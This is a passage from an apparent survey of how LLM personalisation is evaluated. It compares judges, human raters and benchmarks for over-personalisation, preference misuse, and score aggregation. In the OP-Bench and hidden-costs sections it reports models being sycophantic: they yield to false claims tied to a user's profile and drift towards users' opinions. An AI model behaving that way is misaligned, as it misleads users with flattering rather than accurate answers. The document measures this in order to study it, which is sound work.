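The most reliable method was routing. A small classifier predicts one preferred style from the user's messages and adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the system prompt. Spohn and colleagues report a win-loss ratio, the number of users for whom the personalised answer scored higher than the ordinary one divided by the number for whom it scored lower. With Qwen3.5-27B, routing reached 1.79, which means the personalised answer scored higher for about 64% of users, excluding ties. Two methods that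 looked up similar users reached only 1.16 and 1.17.

When the system was given the user's true preference (the oracle condition), the ratio rose to 2.88, or wins for about 74% of users. The gap between 64% and 74% is due to having to infer the preference. With four earlier messages instead of two, routing reached 2.21, or 69%. Even the oracle condition lost for about a quarter of users, partly because the ordinary answer sometimes matched a preference by luck and because short factual answers leave little room for style.

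The random mapping in APM removes real links between traits and tastes. Anxious people may well prefer gentle answers, but in APM they are as likely to dislike them as to like them, so a system that assumes this preference gains nothing on average. This helps show whether a system learns from evidence or relies on stereotypes, which inflated scores in PersonaMem-v2. But it makes the design unsuitable for version (c) of the antibiotics request, where the model is supposed to know what a 12-year-old needs. The users are also simulated, so a high score doesn't show that real people would like the answers.

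### Raters who aren't the user

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared model judges with human raters, using facts about 47 people taken from their real conversations with chatbots. Three raters and five models chose which of these facts should affect the answer to a new request. Each rater chose about 20% of the facts, while the models chose 40% to 60%. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 among the models and 0.43 among the raters, but only 0.30 between models and raters. Several model judges can therefore agree with each other and still disagree with human raters.

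Zhang and colleagues then had the models write personalised answers using only the facts that most raters considered relevant. The raters compared each with a generic answer and judged 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. Every model judge rated the personalised answers more highly than people did. The best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37, while the raters correlated with each other at only 0.33. The inflated ratings are therefore clearer evidence against the judges than the low correlation.

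Some of the inflation came from phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, while human raters scored answers with and without such mentions almost the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias, rating answers with them 0.39 points lower on a five-point scale. Models that used these phrases more often in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges, though with only five models this is weak evidence.

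*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on deliberately planted errors. The benchmark has 403 invented histories, each with one right answer and one that misuses the user's information. For example, a user first insists on meeting online and later prefers a mix of online and in person, but the wrong answer still follows the old rule. The judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it is right, uses the user's information too little, or uses it too much. The table shows results for 100 of the histories.

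| Judge | Recognised too little use | Recognised too much use | Flagged right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

People were much better at noticing when an answer had neglected something about the user. They did less well at noticing when an answer used too much information about the user. Kimi beat them on this, but it also wrongly flagged a quarter of the right answers. Some of people's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about how much weight a preference deserves. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but left it out of the published table, so the best model judge may do better than those listed.

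On the full benchmark, the models labelled 26.6% of the answers that neglected the user's information as using too much of it. A developer who trusted those labels would make the system use even less of that information.

Judges preferred the right answer 89.0% of the time when they saw both answers side by side. When they scored each answer separately, the right one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs, mostly because 35.9% were ties. Side-by-side comparison is therefore a good way to find out which of two systems adapts better, but it can't show whether either is good enough.

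Outside raters also have to imagine someone else's taste. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human raters agreed on 94.4% of ordinary comparisons but only 40% of those written for a particular user. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from very few items. Zhang and colleagues took the new requests from a separate dataset, so the people whose facts the models used had never sent those requests and never saw the answers. Zhang and colleagues say that the user should ideally be the judge.

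### Asking the user

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with users' opinions. They built an assistant that infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. Model judges that saw a simulated user's profile preferred the tailored suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. Five real people in an early trial liked both kinds about equally.

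In the main study, 21 researchers used the assistant for their own questions in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports. They also revealed nine kinds of flaw that the automatic measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated a person's expertise and suggestions that drifted from the question.

Balepur and colleagues then asked model judges to predict the participants' ratings. The judges never beat a baseline that always predicts the most common rating. But that baseline is hard to beat when most people are satisfied, and a judge could detect some of the unsatisfactory answers and still do worse. A tester who repeats this experiment should also report how many of the unsatisfactory answers the judge detected.

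Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference and found that only two ran studies with real end users. Such studies are slow, and small samples give imprecise results. If 21 people each judged one answer and 73% were satisfied, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 87%.

Users also can't judge every aspect of an answer. A 12-year-old can say whether an explanation of antibiotics made sense, but someone with medical knowledge has to check whether it was correct. The child may also overestimate how well they understood the explanation, which a few questions about it would show. When users compare a personalised answer with a generic one, the tester should hide which is which and vary the order, since people may favour an answer because they know it was written for them.

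### Matching the judge to the item

The judge should be the cheapest one that has all the information the verdict depends on. Checking a word limit requires only the text, while checking a dinner suggestion for a vegan also requires knowing that the user is vegan. Whether a user likes an answer depends on their own reaction, which no profile contains. Many items need two judges, one for correctness and one for fit with the user.

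| Type of item | Who should score it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A written limit that a program can count | A verifier | That the program matches the wording of the instruction |
| A written instruction about tone or persona | A model judge with one question per instruction | Agreement with people on a sample |
| A user attribute that rules content in or out, such as an allergy | A program or a narrow question, or entailment if the answer states the fact outright | Whether safe answers fail because they leave something unsaid |
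| A user attribute that affects the manner of the answer, such as age | Narrow questions, plus raters who know such users, such as teachers | Whether an answer that only pretends to know the user scores higher |
| A style that a system must learn from many users' reactions | A model judge with a hidden random mapping, as in APM | That the judge can tell the styles apart, and that there are enough mappings |
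| A request with missing information | A model judge that labels the type of response | Which types real users accept |
| Whether a real person is satisfied | That person | Correctness, with a separate judge |

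## Testing when a preference should not be applied

If every item in a personalisation test comes with a stored preference that the right answer follows, a model that treats every preference as an instruction will get full marks. The test therefore measures obedience and can't show whether the model applies preferences only when they are relevant. *BenchPreS* (2026) makes this objection to both PrefEval and FollowBench, because neither tests whether a model can avoid applying a stored preference that doesn't suit the situation.

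Over-personalisation means using a user's information where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or overridden. To detect it, a test needs items that the model should answer without applying the preference.

### Scoring use and restraint separately

Take a user who prefers vegetarian food. Ten items call for the preference, such as "What should I cook for myself tonight?", and ten don't, such as "What should I feed my new cat?" Three models might score as follows:

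| Model | Follows the preference when it should | Ignores it when it should | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies it | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/20 |
| Never applies it | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/20 |
| Selects | 8/10 | 9/10 | 17/20 |

On the first ten items alone, the model that always applies the preference would score 10 and the selective model would score 8. Adding a few items that don't call for the preference and reporting the total wouldn't solve the problem. With 90 items that call for the preference and ten that don't, the first model would score 90% and the selective one only 81%.

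Testers should therefore report the two rates separately. They can also subtract the rate of wrong use from the rate of right use, which gives 80 − 10 = 70 points for the selective model and zero for the other two.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) applies this difference to 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request stay the same and only the circumstances change. In one pair, the stored preference is to drink no coffee except single-origin pour-over, and the user asks what to buy at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second.

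Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, first chose between four written replies. For seven of them, the difference between right and wrong use of the preference was 51 to 65 points. When the models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations in a pair properly only 3.6% to 18.3% of the time, and used the preference in both 71.0% to 92.0% of the time. For example, Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn coffee, but its own answer told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

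The free-text results depend on a single model judge, and they exclude pairs where an answer covered both possibilities. A pair fails if the answer in the second situation relies on the preference, even implicitly. Testers who copy the design should therefore check how their judge treats an answer that mentions the preference only to say it doesn't apply.

### Building items that call for restraint

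In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) sort over-personalisation into irrelevance, sycophancy (giving way to the user at the expense of accuracy or neutrality) and repetition. They took long conversations from an existing dataset, extracted a profile of each of 20 users, and had language models write questions that would tempt an assistant into each error. Two people reviewed every question. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, with higher scores meaning less over-personalisation.

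| Error | What the 1,700 items contain | No memory | Retrieved memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | A question outside the user's interests (318) | 99.9 | 77.6 |
| Irrelevance | A question that sounds related to the user but isn't about them (100) | 99.6 | 59.0 |
| Sycophancy | A false claim linked to the profile (100) | 81.0 | 38.6 |
| Sycophancy | An invitation to take the user's side on a question of values (100) | 83.4 | 43.4 |
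| Sycophancy | A reference to a memory that doesn't exist (200) | 68.5 | 26.8 |
| Repetition | Different questions about one interest (882) | 71.9 | 63.3 |

In an item of the first type, a user who often talks about cooking asks the model to explain the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. The repetition score is 1 minus the average similarity between a model's whole answers, so it doesn't show whether the repeated part concerns the user.

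Across all the models and memory systems, adding memory lowered the average score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The drop is less informative on the irrelevance items, because a model with no memory can't mention the user's cooking and so needs no restraint to score 99.9. Used alone, OP-Bench would give the highest score to a system that stored nothing, which is the opposite fault to that of a test that rewards only the use of stored information.

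Hu and colleagues pair OP-Bench with LoCoMo, a test of recall based on the same conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system MemOS scored higher than simple retrieval on recall (77.9 against 48.7) but lower on OP-Bench (41.9 against 56.0). Filtering or compressing the memories before the model answered improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but the methods with the larger gains often made recall worse, by up to 8.5%.

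*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the successor to PersonaMem-v2, scores both whether a model uses personal details and whether it leaves them out when they don't apply. It builds 200 user histories from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions and adds invented chats, calendars and sensitive life events. Five tasks test for over-personalisation, such as a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery. The next table compares two models, first with the user's full history and then with only the short notes each model wrote from it.

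| What the model has to do | GPT-5.5, history | GPT-5.5, notes | Gemini 3.5 Flash, history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question without forcing in preferences | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Avoid mentioning a sensitive event, such as a breakup | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Leave out preferences that would be awkward or that the user has ruled out | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
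| Stop recommending the same topic in a feed | 76.0 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 |
| Stop returning to the same preference in chat | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

On the first three tasks, notes made GPT-5.5 somewhat worse and Gemini much better. On the sensitive-event task, Gemini leaked private information in 36.6% of its answers with the full history and 6.5% with notes. When Jiang and colleagues put 40 of the original sensitive posts back alongside the notes, restraint scores fell by 5.5 points for Gemini and 2.5 for GPT-5.5. Adding 40 ordinary posts changed the scores by less than a point, so the length of the extra text didn't cause the drop.

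An "over-personalization tax" is a loss of restraint that can come with better use of personal information. With notes, GPT-5.5's score for personalised chatbot answers rose from 46.6 to 57.7, but its restraint on general questions fell. Gemini improved on both, from 45.3 to 52.5 on personalised answers and from 75.1 to 78.0 on general questions. Better use of personal information doesn't always reduce restraint, so a tester has to measure both for each model, with the memory system it will run on.

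### Recognising that a preference doesn't apply

A model may over-personalise because it can't tell that a preference shouldn't be applied, or it may be able to tell and apply it anyway. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, September 2026) separated these cases by having models label each stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress".

Jang and colleagues took their items from two benchmarks. BenchPreS tests whether a preference suits a particular recipient and task. RPEval, from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), has three labels: ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. They counted the last two as Apply.

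Four open models labelled the preferences, wrote an answer, or did both in one response. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how strongly it reflected preferences that it should have left out. The table gives the results for BenchPreS.

| Model | Correct Suppress labels, labels only | Leakage, answer only | Correct Suppress labels, labels then answer | Leakage, labels then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
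| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 9.33 | 19% | 8.62 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 9.04 | 66% | 6.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 | 77% | 3.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 9.44 | 90% | 1.83 |

All four models could usually label which preferences to leave out, but when they only wrote an answer, they included nearly all of those preferences. When they did both, their labels became less accurate. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model more often chose the wrong label and followed it than chose the right label and then didn't follow it. The errors therefore come mainly from the labelling, which changes when the model also has to answer, and less from the writing.

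To measure the change, Jang and colleagues calculated a score for each preference from the probabilities the model gave to the two labels:

*s* = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress)

A positive score means the model favours Apply. Suppose a model gives +2 to a preference that fits and −2 to one that doesn't. If the instruction to write an answer adds 3 to both, the scores become +5 and +1, and the model applies both preferences, even though it still correctly scores the fitting one 4 points higher.

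The real models behaved in much the same way. For Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, an instruction to write a personalised answer after labelling raised the average score by about 3.0, whereas an instruction to write only "Task completed." raised it by 0.1. The model's ability to rank the preferences barely changed. Subtracting a fixed correction, estimated from separate items, raised its share of correct Suppress labels from 15% to 71%. The correction also made the models miss some preferences that did apply.

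This shift can't explain all the leakage. Gemma labelled 90% of the Suppress preferences correctly even when it also had to answer, yet its leakage was 9.44 when it wrote an answer without labelling first. It may not make a separate decision about each preference unless the prompt requires one. Labelling the preferences in a separate call didn't always reduce leakage. On RPEval's implicit preferences, both Ministral models leaked more with separate calls than when they labelled and answered in one.

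The results resemble those of Su and Cardie, whose models could often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely asked about it. A test that collects only labels would greatly overstate how well a model avoids applying a preference when it shouldn't, so testers should score written answers and use the labels to find the cause of a failure.

### What an applied preference can cost

Even a suitable preference can make the rest of the answer worse. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) added preferences such as "I prefer answers that provide cultural context" to about 7,200 multiple-choice questions. The preferences concerned only how to present the answer, so the correct option never changed. The researchers treated preferences that dictated a method, such as solving equations by substitution, as constraints and excluded them.

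The main measure, the breakage rate, is the share of previously correct answers that a model gets wrong once it is given a preference. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 26.3% for Mistral-7B and 21.9% for Janus-7B, a version of Mistral trained on user preferences. Gemma-2-9B's rate was only 10.8%, so not all small models do that badly. In one published example, a model was asked how many times a cat can die. It correctly chose "once" without a preference, but chose the option about nine lives for a user who liked context and background.

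Breakage counts the correct answers a model loses when given preferences, but not those it gains. Okite and colleagues also report how far the correct answers with and without preferences overlap, so we can calculate the gains. For every 100 questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly without preferences, it lost five and gained about four others when given them, so its accuracy hardly fell. Mistral-7B lost about 26 and gained about 13.

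Not all the breakage comes from tailoring the answer. Llama 3.3 70B's breakage rate was 5.6% with a relevant preference and 5.5% with five irrelevant ones, such as a liking for vegan skincare. A tester who wants to measure how much breakage adapting causes should therefore include irrelevant preferences as a control.

In the experiment, preferences also interfered with a stated constraint. The prompt told the models to choose one of the lettered options. When a preference was added, 10 of 12 models failed more often to give a usable letter, and for eight of them the failure rate rose by more than 40%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 1% to 1.5% would count. Still, a tester who saw only the runs with preferences would underestimate how well these models follow a format instruction.

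A correct answer can also leave out things the user needed. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (August 2026) had 13 models answer 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 personas. For each request, they pooled the options from all the answers, about 20 in total, and marked which would be useful to each persona.

GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options when it had no profile and 34.2% when it had one. The share fell for all 13 models, and which options they left out varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health. Some users may prefer a short list, so a narrower answer isn't always worse. But these were options that suited the persona, so a poor fit doesn't explain why they disappeared. (A model did the marking, and human annotators agreed with it 84% of the time.)

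Wang and colleagues also scored how well models resisted drifting towards the user's opinion, where 100 means no drift. Adding a profile lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.1 to 0.9 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 99.5 to 64.6. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of responses switched to the opposite side. The models were therefore responding to the content of the preference, not just to the presence of a profile.

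Prompting Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider whether it needed the user's information before answering raised its score for avoiding irrelevant personal references from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. A test that checks only for unnecessary mentions of the user would miss most of the narrowing.

### When a stated constraint and a stored preference disagree

*Beyond Preference Following* (Ji, Sun and Lu, 2026) gives each of 64 rewriting tasks four different stored preferences: one that is compatible with the request, one that is irrelevant to it, one that competes with a goal the request only suggests, and one that breaks a requirement.

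In one task, a user asks for a notice that a workshop has moved, lists the facts it must contain, and suggests opening with the new room and time. The user's stored preference for explaining the reason first competes with that suggestion, but a notice that follows the preference can still contain every fact. By contrast, when a user who usually likes conversational writing asks for a formal rewrite, no rewrite can satisfy both the preference and the request.

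When the preference competed only with a suggestion, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met all the requirements and followed the preference at almost the same rate, 67.7% and 67.2%. When the preference conflicted with a requirement, DeepSeek followed the preference and failed the task in 9.9% of its answers, while the judge confirmed no such case for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Ji and colleagues count a failure as an override only if the answer also follows the conflicting preference, since a model can miss a requirement for other reasons. They also run every task without a profile. If a model still writes an informal text, the stored preference didn't cause the failure.

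They found no confirmed case of a model applying an irrelevant preference, which seems to contradict the high rates of misuse in PairPref. The results probably differ because their preferences state when they apply, for instance "for room relocation notices", whereas in PairPref the model has to infer this from the situation.

When a stated constraint conflicts with a preference, the constraint should normally take priority. Ji and colleagues build this priority into their benchmark, however strong the preference, because a user's usual habit may not suit the requirements of a new task. Hu and colleagues similarly hold that personalisation must serve what the user wants at that moment. They cite research in which unnecessary personal references made messages harder to process and more intrusive.

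These are reasons for a rule, but neither benchmark asked people whose own preference had clashed with their request. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) argues against deciding in advance when personalisation is desirable. Its researchers showed users responses that used their stored information in different ways, then trained a model on their choices. This is a good way to settle questions that the request leaves open, such as how much longer an answer should be for someone who likes detail. It is less persuasive when the user has written "under 50 words", because they have already chosen the length.

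The constraint overrides a preference only on the points it covers. If someone who likes everyday examples asks for an explanation in under 50 words, the answer must keep to that limit but can still contain an example. The same reasoning helps with a case that Clark and colleagues left open, in which GPT-5 Chat had a stored instruction to be concise and then received a request for three paragraphs. The later and more specific instruction should take priority, so a three-paragraph answer passes.

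Some stored information should be harder for a request to override. Ji and colleagues point out that a profile can contain non-negotiable requirements while the request expresses only a flexible wish. A user with a peanut allergy who asks for a traditional pad thai recipe still has the allergy, so the answer should replace the peanuts or include a warning. If the user explicitly asks for crushed peanuts, they may be cooking for someone else, and a short clarifying question is better than refusing or complying without comment. Asking about every small conflict would be excessive, so testers should decide before the run which attributes justify a question.

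Items where a stored preference contradicts a written requirement belong with the instruction-following tests. The model passes if it meets the requirement, and the preference is included to test whether it stops the model from doing so.

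## How mixing the two kinds of test distorts a score

Suppose that model A meets 95% of the requirements stated in a prompt and 40% of those it has to infer from information about the user, while model B meets 85% and 65%. If a benchmark averages all its items into one score, the mix of items decides which model comes first:

| Share of items with stated requirements | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
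| 80% | 84 | 81 |
| 71.4% | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| 50% | 67.5 | 75 |

Each model behaves the same way in all three rows. A leads by 10 points on stated requirements and B leads by 25 on inferred ones, so they tie when stated requirements make up 25 / (10 + 25), or about 71%, of the items. The same calculation works for any two models that each lead on one kind of item. On AlpsBench, for example, Llama-4 Maverick led Gemini 3 Flash by 2 points on constraints but trailed it by 57 on preferences. They would tie if about 97% of the items were constraints, so Gemini would come first in nearly any mixture.

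The scoring rule also changes the size of B's lead. If every item contains one stated and one inferred requirement, and a model must meet both to pass, A passes 38% of items and B passes 55%, assuming that the two kinds of failure are independent. B then leads by 17 points, compared with 7.5 when scores on the two kinds of requirement are averaged.

A mixed score can also hide a decline. If an update raises a model's score on stated requirements by 5 points and lowers its score on inferred ones by 10, a benchmark in which 80% of the items test stated requirements shows a 2-point improvement. People who rely on the model to remember their circumstances would find it worse.

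### Credit for lucky defaults

If 70% of the users in a test are beginners and the rest are specialists, a model that always writes for beginners scores 70%. A model that scores 80% has therefore gained only 10 of the remaining 30 points:

share of the possible gain = (score − default) / (100 − default)

In this case the result is one third. The formula is PrefDisco's normalised score with 100 in place of the oracle score, and it is just as unstable when the default score is close to the maximum.

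The correction can change how far apart two models seem. If default answers would meet 30% of the inferred requirements in the first example, model A's raw score of 40% is 14% of the possible gain over those answers, and model B's 65% is 50% of it. The correction therefore takes A's score from more than half of B's to less than a third.

A tester could subtract either of two baselines from a model's score. Subtracting the model's own score without the user information shows how much the model gained from that information. Subtracting the score of the best fixed answer, such as always writing for beginners, shows whether the model does better than a system that ignores its users. Testers should report which baseline they used. Tests of stated constraints need a similar check, such as a comparison with the score of a program that always prints "AAA".

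Even a corrected average doesn't show which users benefit. One model might succeed with 95% of beginners and 45% of specialists, and another with 80% of each group. If beginners make up 70% of the test, both models score 80%. If the two groups count equally, the first model scores 70% and the second 80%. With that equal weighting, a model that always writes for beginners scores 50%.

### Giving the missing context to judges and models

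Many general benchmarks contain items of this kind without labelling them. Malaviya and colleagues examined 3,580 queries from five test sets, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. GPT-4o labelled 76.2% of them open-ended, 18.7% subjective, 18.3% incomplete and 1.9% ambiguous, and could give a query several labels. The answer to an open-ended query doesn't always depend on who is asking, so the 76.2% figure overstates the problem. A better guide is the 1,881 queries (53%) that three models all classified as needing more context.

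For each of those queries, models wrote about nine follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. One follow-up question for the query "Is coffee good for you?" is "Do you have hypertension?" GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers described a consistent user. People who checked a sample rated about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

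Malaviya and colleagues then compared pairs of models in three settings:

- **No context:** The models and the judges see only the query.
- **Context for the judge:** The models see only the query, but the judges also see the follow-up questions and answers.
- **Context for both:** The models see the questions and answers too.

For each pair of models in each setting, three people judged the answers to each of 100 queries, and five model judges compared answers from a much larger set. Without context, the human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 48.8% to 40.2%. When both the raters and the models had the context, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 52.8% to 33.0%. The remaining comparisons were ties. The table shows the first model's lead in each pair, in percentage points.

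| Pair | Judges | No context | Context for the judge | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −8.5 | −9.7 | +19.8 |
| | Models | −13.9 | +7.7 | +36.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21.3 | +9.4 | +31.1 |
| | Models | +0.3 | −9.7 | +50.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15.3 | −13.3 | +14.9 |
| | Models | +16.0 | −6.3 | +28.0 |

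For human raters, two of the three pairs changed order, while Claude stayed ahead of Llama throughout. These results come from few comparisons. GPT-4o won 33 comparisons against Gemini and lost 40 without context, then won 48 and lost 30 when both had it. The first difference could easily be chance, and the second is borderline. It is therefore safer to say that context moved people's preferences towards GPT-4o than that it reversed an established ranking.

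### What each setting measures

When only the judge has the context, neither model is told that the user has hypertension. An answer that happens to discuss blood pressure wins because the model's default response suits this user, or because the answer covers many cases. This setting is a baseline condition with a better-informed judge, so a model can't raise its score by adapting to the user.

When the models have the context too, each prompt contains about nine extra pieces of information. Some are stated constraints, and others are user attributes whose implications the model has to work out. But the model doesn't have to find any of them in an old conversation or ask for them, and Malaviya and colleagues call them constraints. This setting is therefore much closer to an instruction-following test than the other two settings.

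The flip in ranking between Gemini and GPT-4o mostly reflects a change in the ability tested. When only the human raters saw the context, the gap between the models changed by about one point, and the raters still preferred Gemini's default answers. When the models saw it too, the gap moved 29.5 points in GPT-4o's favour and the order reversed. If the raters had originally misjudged the default answers because they knew too little about the user, giving them the context should have been enough to change their preference.

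By contrast, giving context to the model judges alone moved GPT-4o's lead by 21.6 points, and giving it to the models as well added another 28.6. But the judges' prompt changed when they received the context. Instead of asking which response was better, it told them to choose the one that "incorporates more of the constraints from the context". Some of the 21.6-point shift may come from this new criterion. A tester could measure how much by keeping the new instructions and giving the judge another user's context.

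Giving context only to the judge can help show which users default answers suit. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default answers would be to different kinds of user. The answers seemed to suit people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts, and to favour Western cultural contexts, middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Malaviya and colleagues say that they would need stronger correlations between the judge's ratings and human ratings to be confident in these findings. On 25 queries for each attribute, the correlations were 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. If the pattern is real, a test with mostly young, well-off Western users would score default answers too highly.

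They also gave GPT-4o each attribute in the prompt and checked whether the model adapted equally well to every value. The differences were especially large for length, level of detail, gender and age group. Length and level of detail are ordinary writing instructions, so a low score for "adapting to context" can come from poor instruction following.

### More agreement, but about what?

Malaviya and colleagues interpret their results differently. They argue that judges without context make arbitrary choices, and that context makes an evaluation more reliable. Their main evidence is how often individual judges agreed with the majority:

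| Judges | No context | Context for the judge | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% to 71% | 71% to 75% | 74% to 76% |
| Models | 64% to 73% | 75% to 81% | 75% to 76% |

All the increases for model judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six for people was. Three people who chose between two answers at random would average 75% on this measure, because at least two of them always agree. If ties were as likely as either answer, they would average 63%. Agreement without context was therefore not far from chance, which supports the claim that such judgements are often arbitrary. Judges with context also cited surface features such as style less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

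Context probably makes the verdicts more consistent, and it seems to do so largely by giving judges a checklist. When one response met more of the requirements in the follow-up answers than the other, agreement rose to between 77% and 83%. Counting met requirements is easier than imagining what an unknown person would like, but it also makes the test more like one of instruction following.

A test can be reliable without being valid. A word-counting verifier is perfectly reliable, but its verdicts are no evidence of whether a model adapts to its users. The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers look, among other evidence, for scores that correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent evidence) and correlate less with tests of different abilities (discriminant evidence). If scores with context for both measured personalisation, they should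 track scores on RealPref or CUPID more closely than scores on IFEval. A tester could check this by running the same models on all of these tests.

Benchmark designers often leave such questions unanswered. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Zhou and Shbita show that a combined score can hide an improvement. In their task, models turn a written description into a diagram. Adding worked examples and adjusting the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for the logic of its diagrams from 67.7 to 80.6, and Granite 3.3 8B's from 58.9 to 73.9. But both models' combined scores fell, probably because the diagrams became worse in other respects, such as completeness. A tester who saw only the combined score would have dropped a change that fixed one of the main faults. Zhou and Shbita recommend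 that a benchmark's documentation name the aspects of behaviour the benchmark measures and explicitly exclude the others.

### Separate categories in MultiChallenge

Two well-known benchmarks already score instruction following apart from the use of information about the user. In Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), *MultiChallenge*, the test consists of 273 conversations of up to ten turns, and two of its four categories match the distinction closely:

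- **Instruction retention** (69 conversations): The user gives an instruction in the first message and says that it applies throughout. For example, someone planning a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18.
- **Inference memory** (113 conversations): The last request depends on something the user mentioned earlier. For example, a user looking for a restaurant says that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her.

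The other categories test whether a model can return to an earlier version of a text and whether it stays consistent with its previous answers. A model judge answers one yes-or-no question about each response, such as whether any of the recipes contain nuts.

The two relevant categories separated the models of the time, according to human raters:

| Model | Instruction retention | Inference memory | Average of all four |
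|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 37.3 | 41.4 |
| o1-preview | 34.3 | 41.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.4 | 15.3 | 20.0 |

Claude's average is higher than o1-preview's, but o1-preview did slightly better at using what the user had said, though only by about five conversations, which could be chance. The comparison between o1-preview and Gemini is clearer. They were almost equal at retaining instructions, but o1-preview scored 26 points higher on inference memory.

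Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations where at least three of six leading models failed, so the difficulty of each category depends partly on which conversations passed this filter. The first row therefore doesn't show that Claude was worse at remembering users than at following instructions. Comparing models within a category is fairer, although the filter also puts the six models used for it at a disadvantage.

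Scores have risen a lot since then. The latest ranking from Scale Labs, which maintains the benchmark, has GPT-6.1 Sol first with an overall score of 82.0, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7 and Muse Spark with 75.5. The most recent category scores are in *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026), which reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.0 on inference memory but 65.7 overall. If the four categories have equal weight, as in the original averages, its other three scores averaged only about 60. Someone who relied on the overall score to choose a model for remembering users' circumstances would have underestimated it by 16 points. Gupta and Siegel found that models had improved most on the two categories described above, while the best score for returning to earlier versions was still 57.5. A low overall score can therefore come from weakness in an ability that has little to do with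 either instructions or users.

### Separate categories in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, and a model judge checks which of them the answer meets. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the total points for the criteria met, including negative ones, divided by the highest possible total. Scores below zero count as zero.

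Each criterion belongs to one of five categories, called axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, instruction following and context awareness. In one example, an answer can earn five points for putting an emergency referral early, which counts as completeness, and five for not asking for unnecessary details, which counts as context awareness. An answer that does only one of these scores 0.5, so the total alone doesn't show which one it missed.

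The context-awareness axis itself combines personalisation, which here means adapting to cues such as the user's role, region or earlier messages, with asking a question when information is missing. A model that never asks and a model that never adapts could get the same score, so a tester would need to split these criteria again.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japan with physicians' help and tested 18 models. The table shows the scores of six models and the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

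| Model | Instruction following | Context awareness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.819 | 0.339 | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.754 | 0.610 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.754 | 0.459 | 0.488 |
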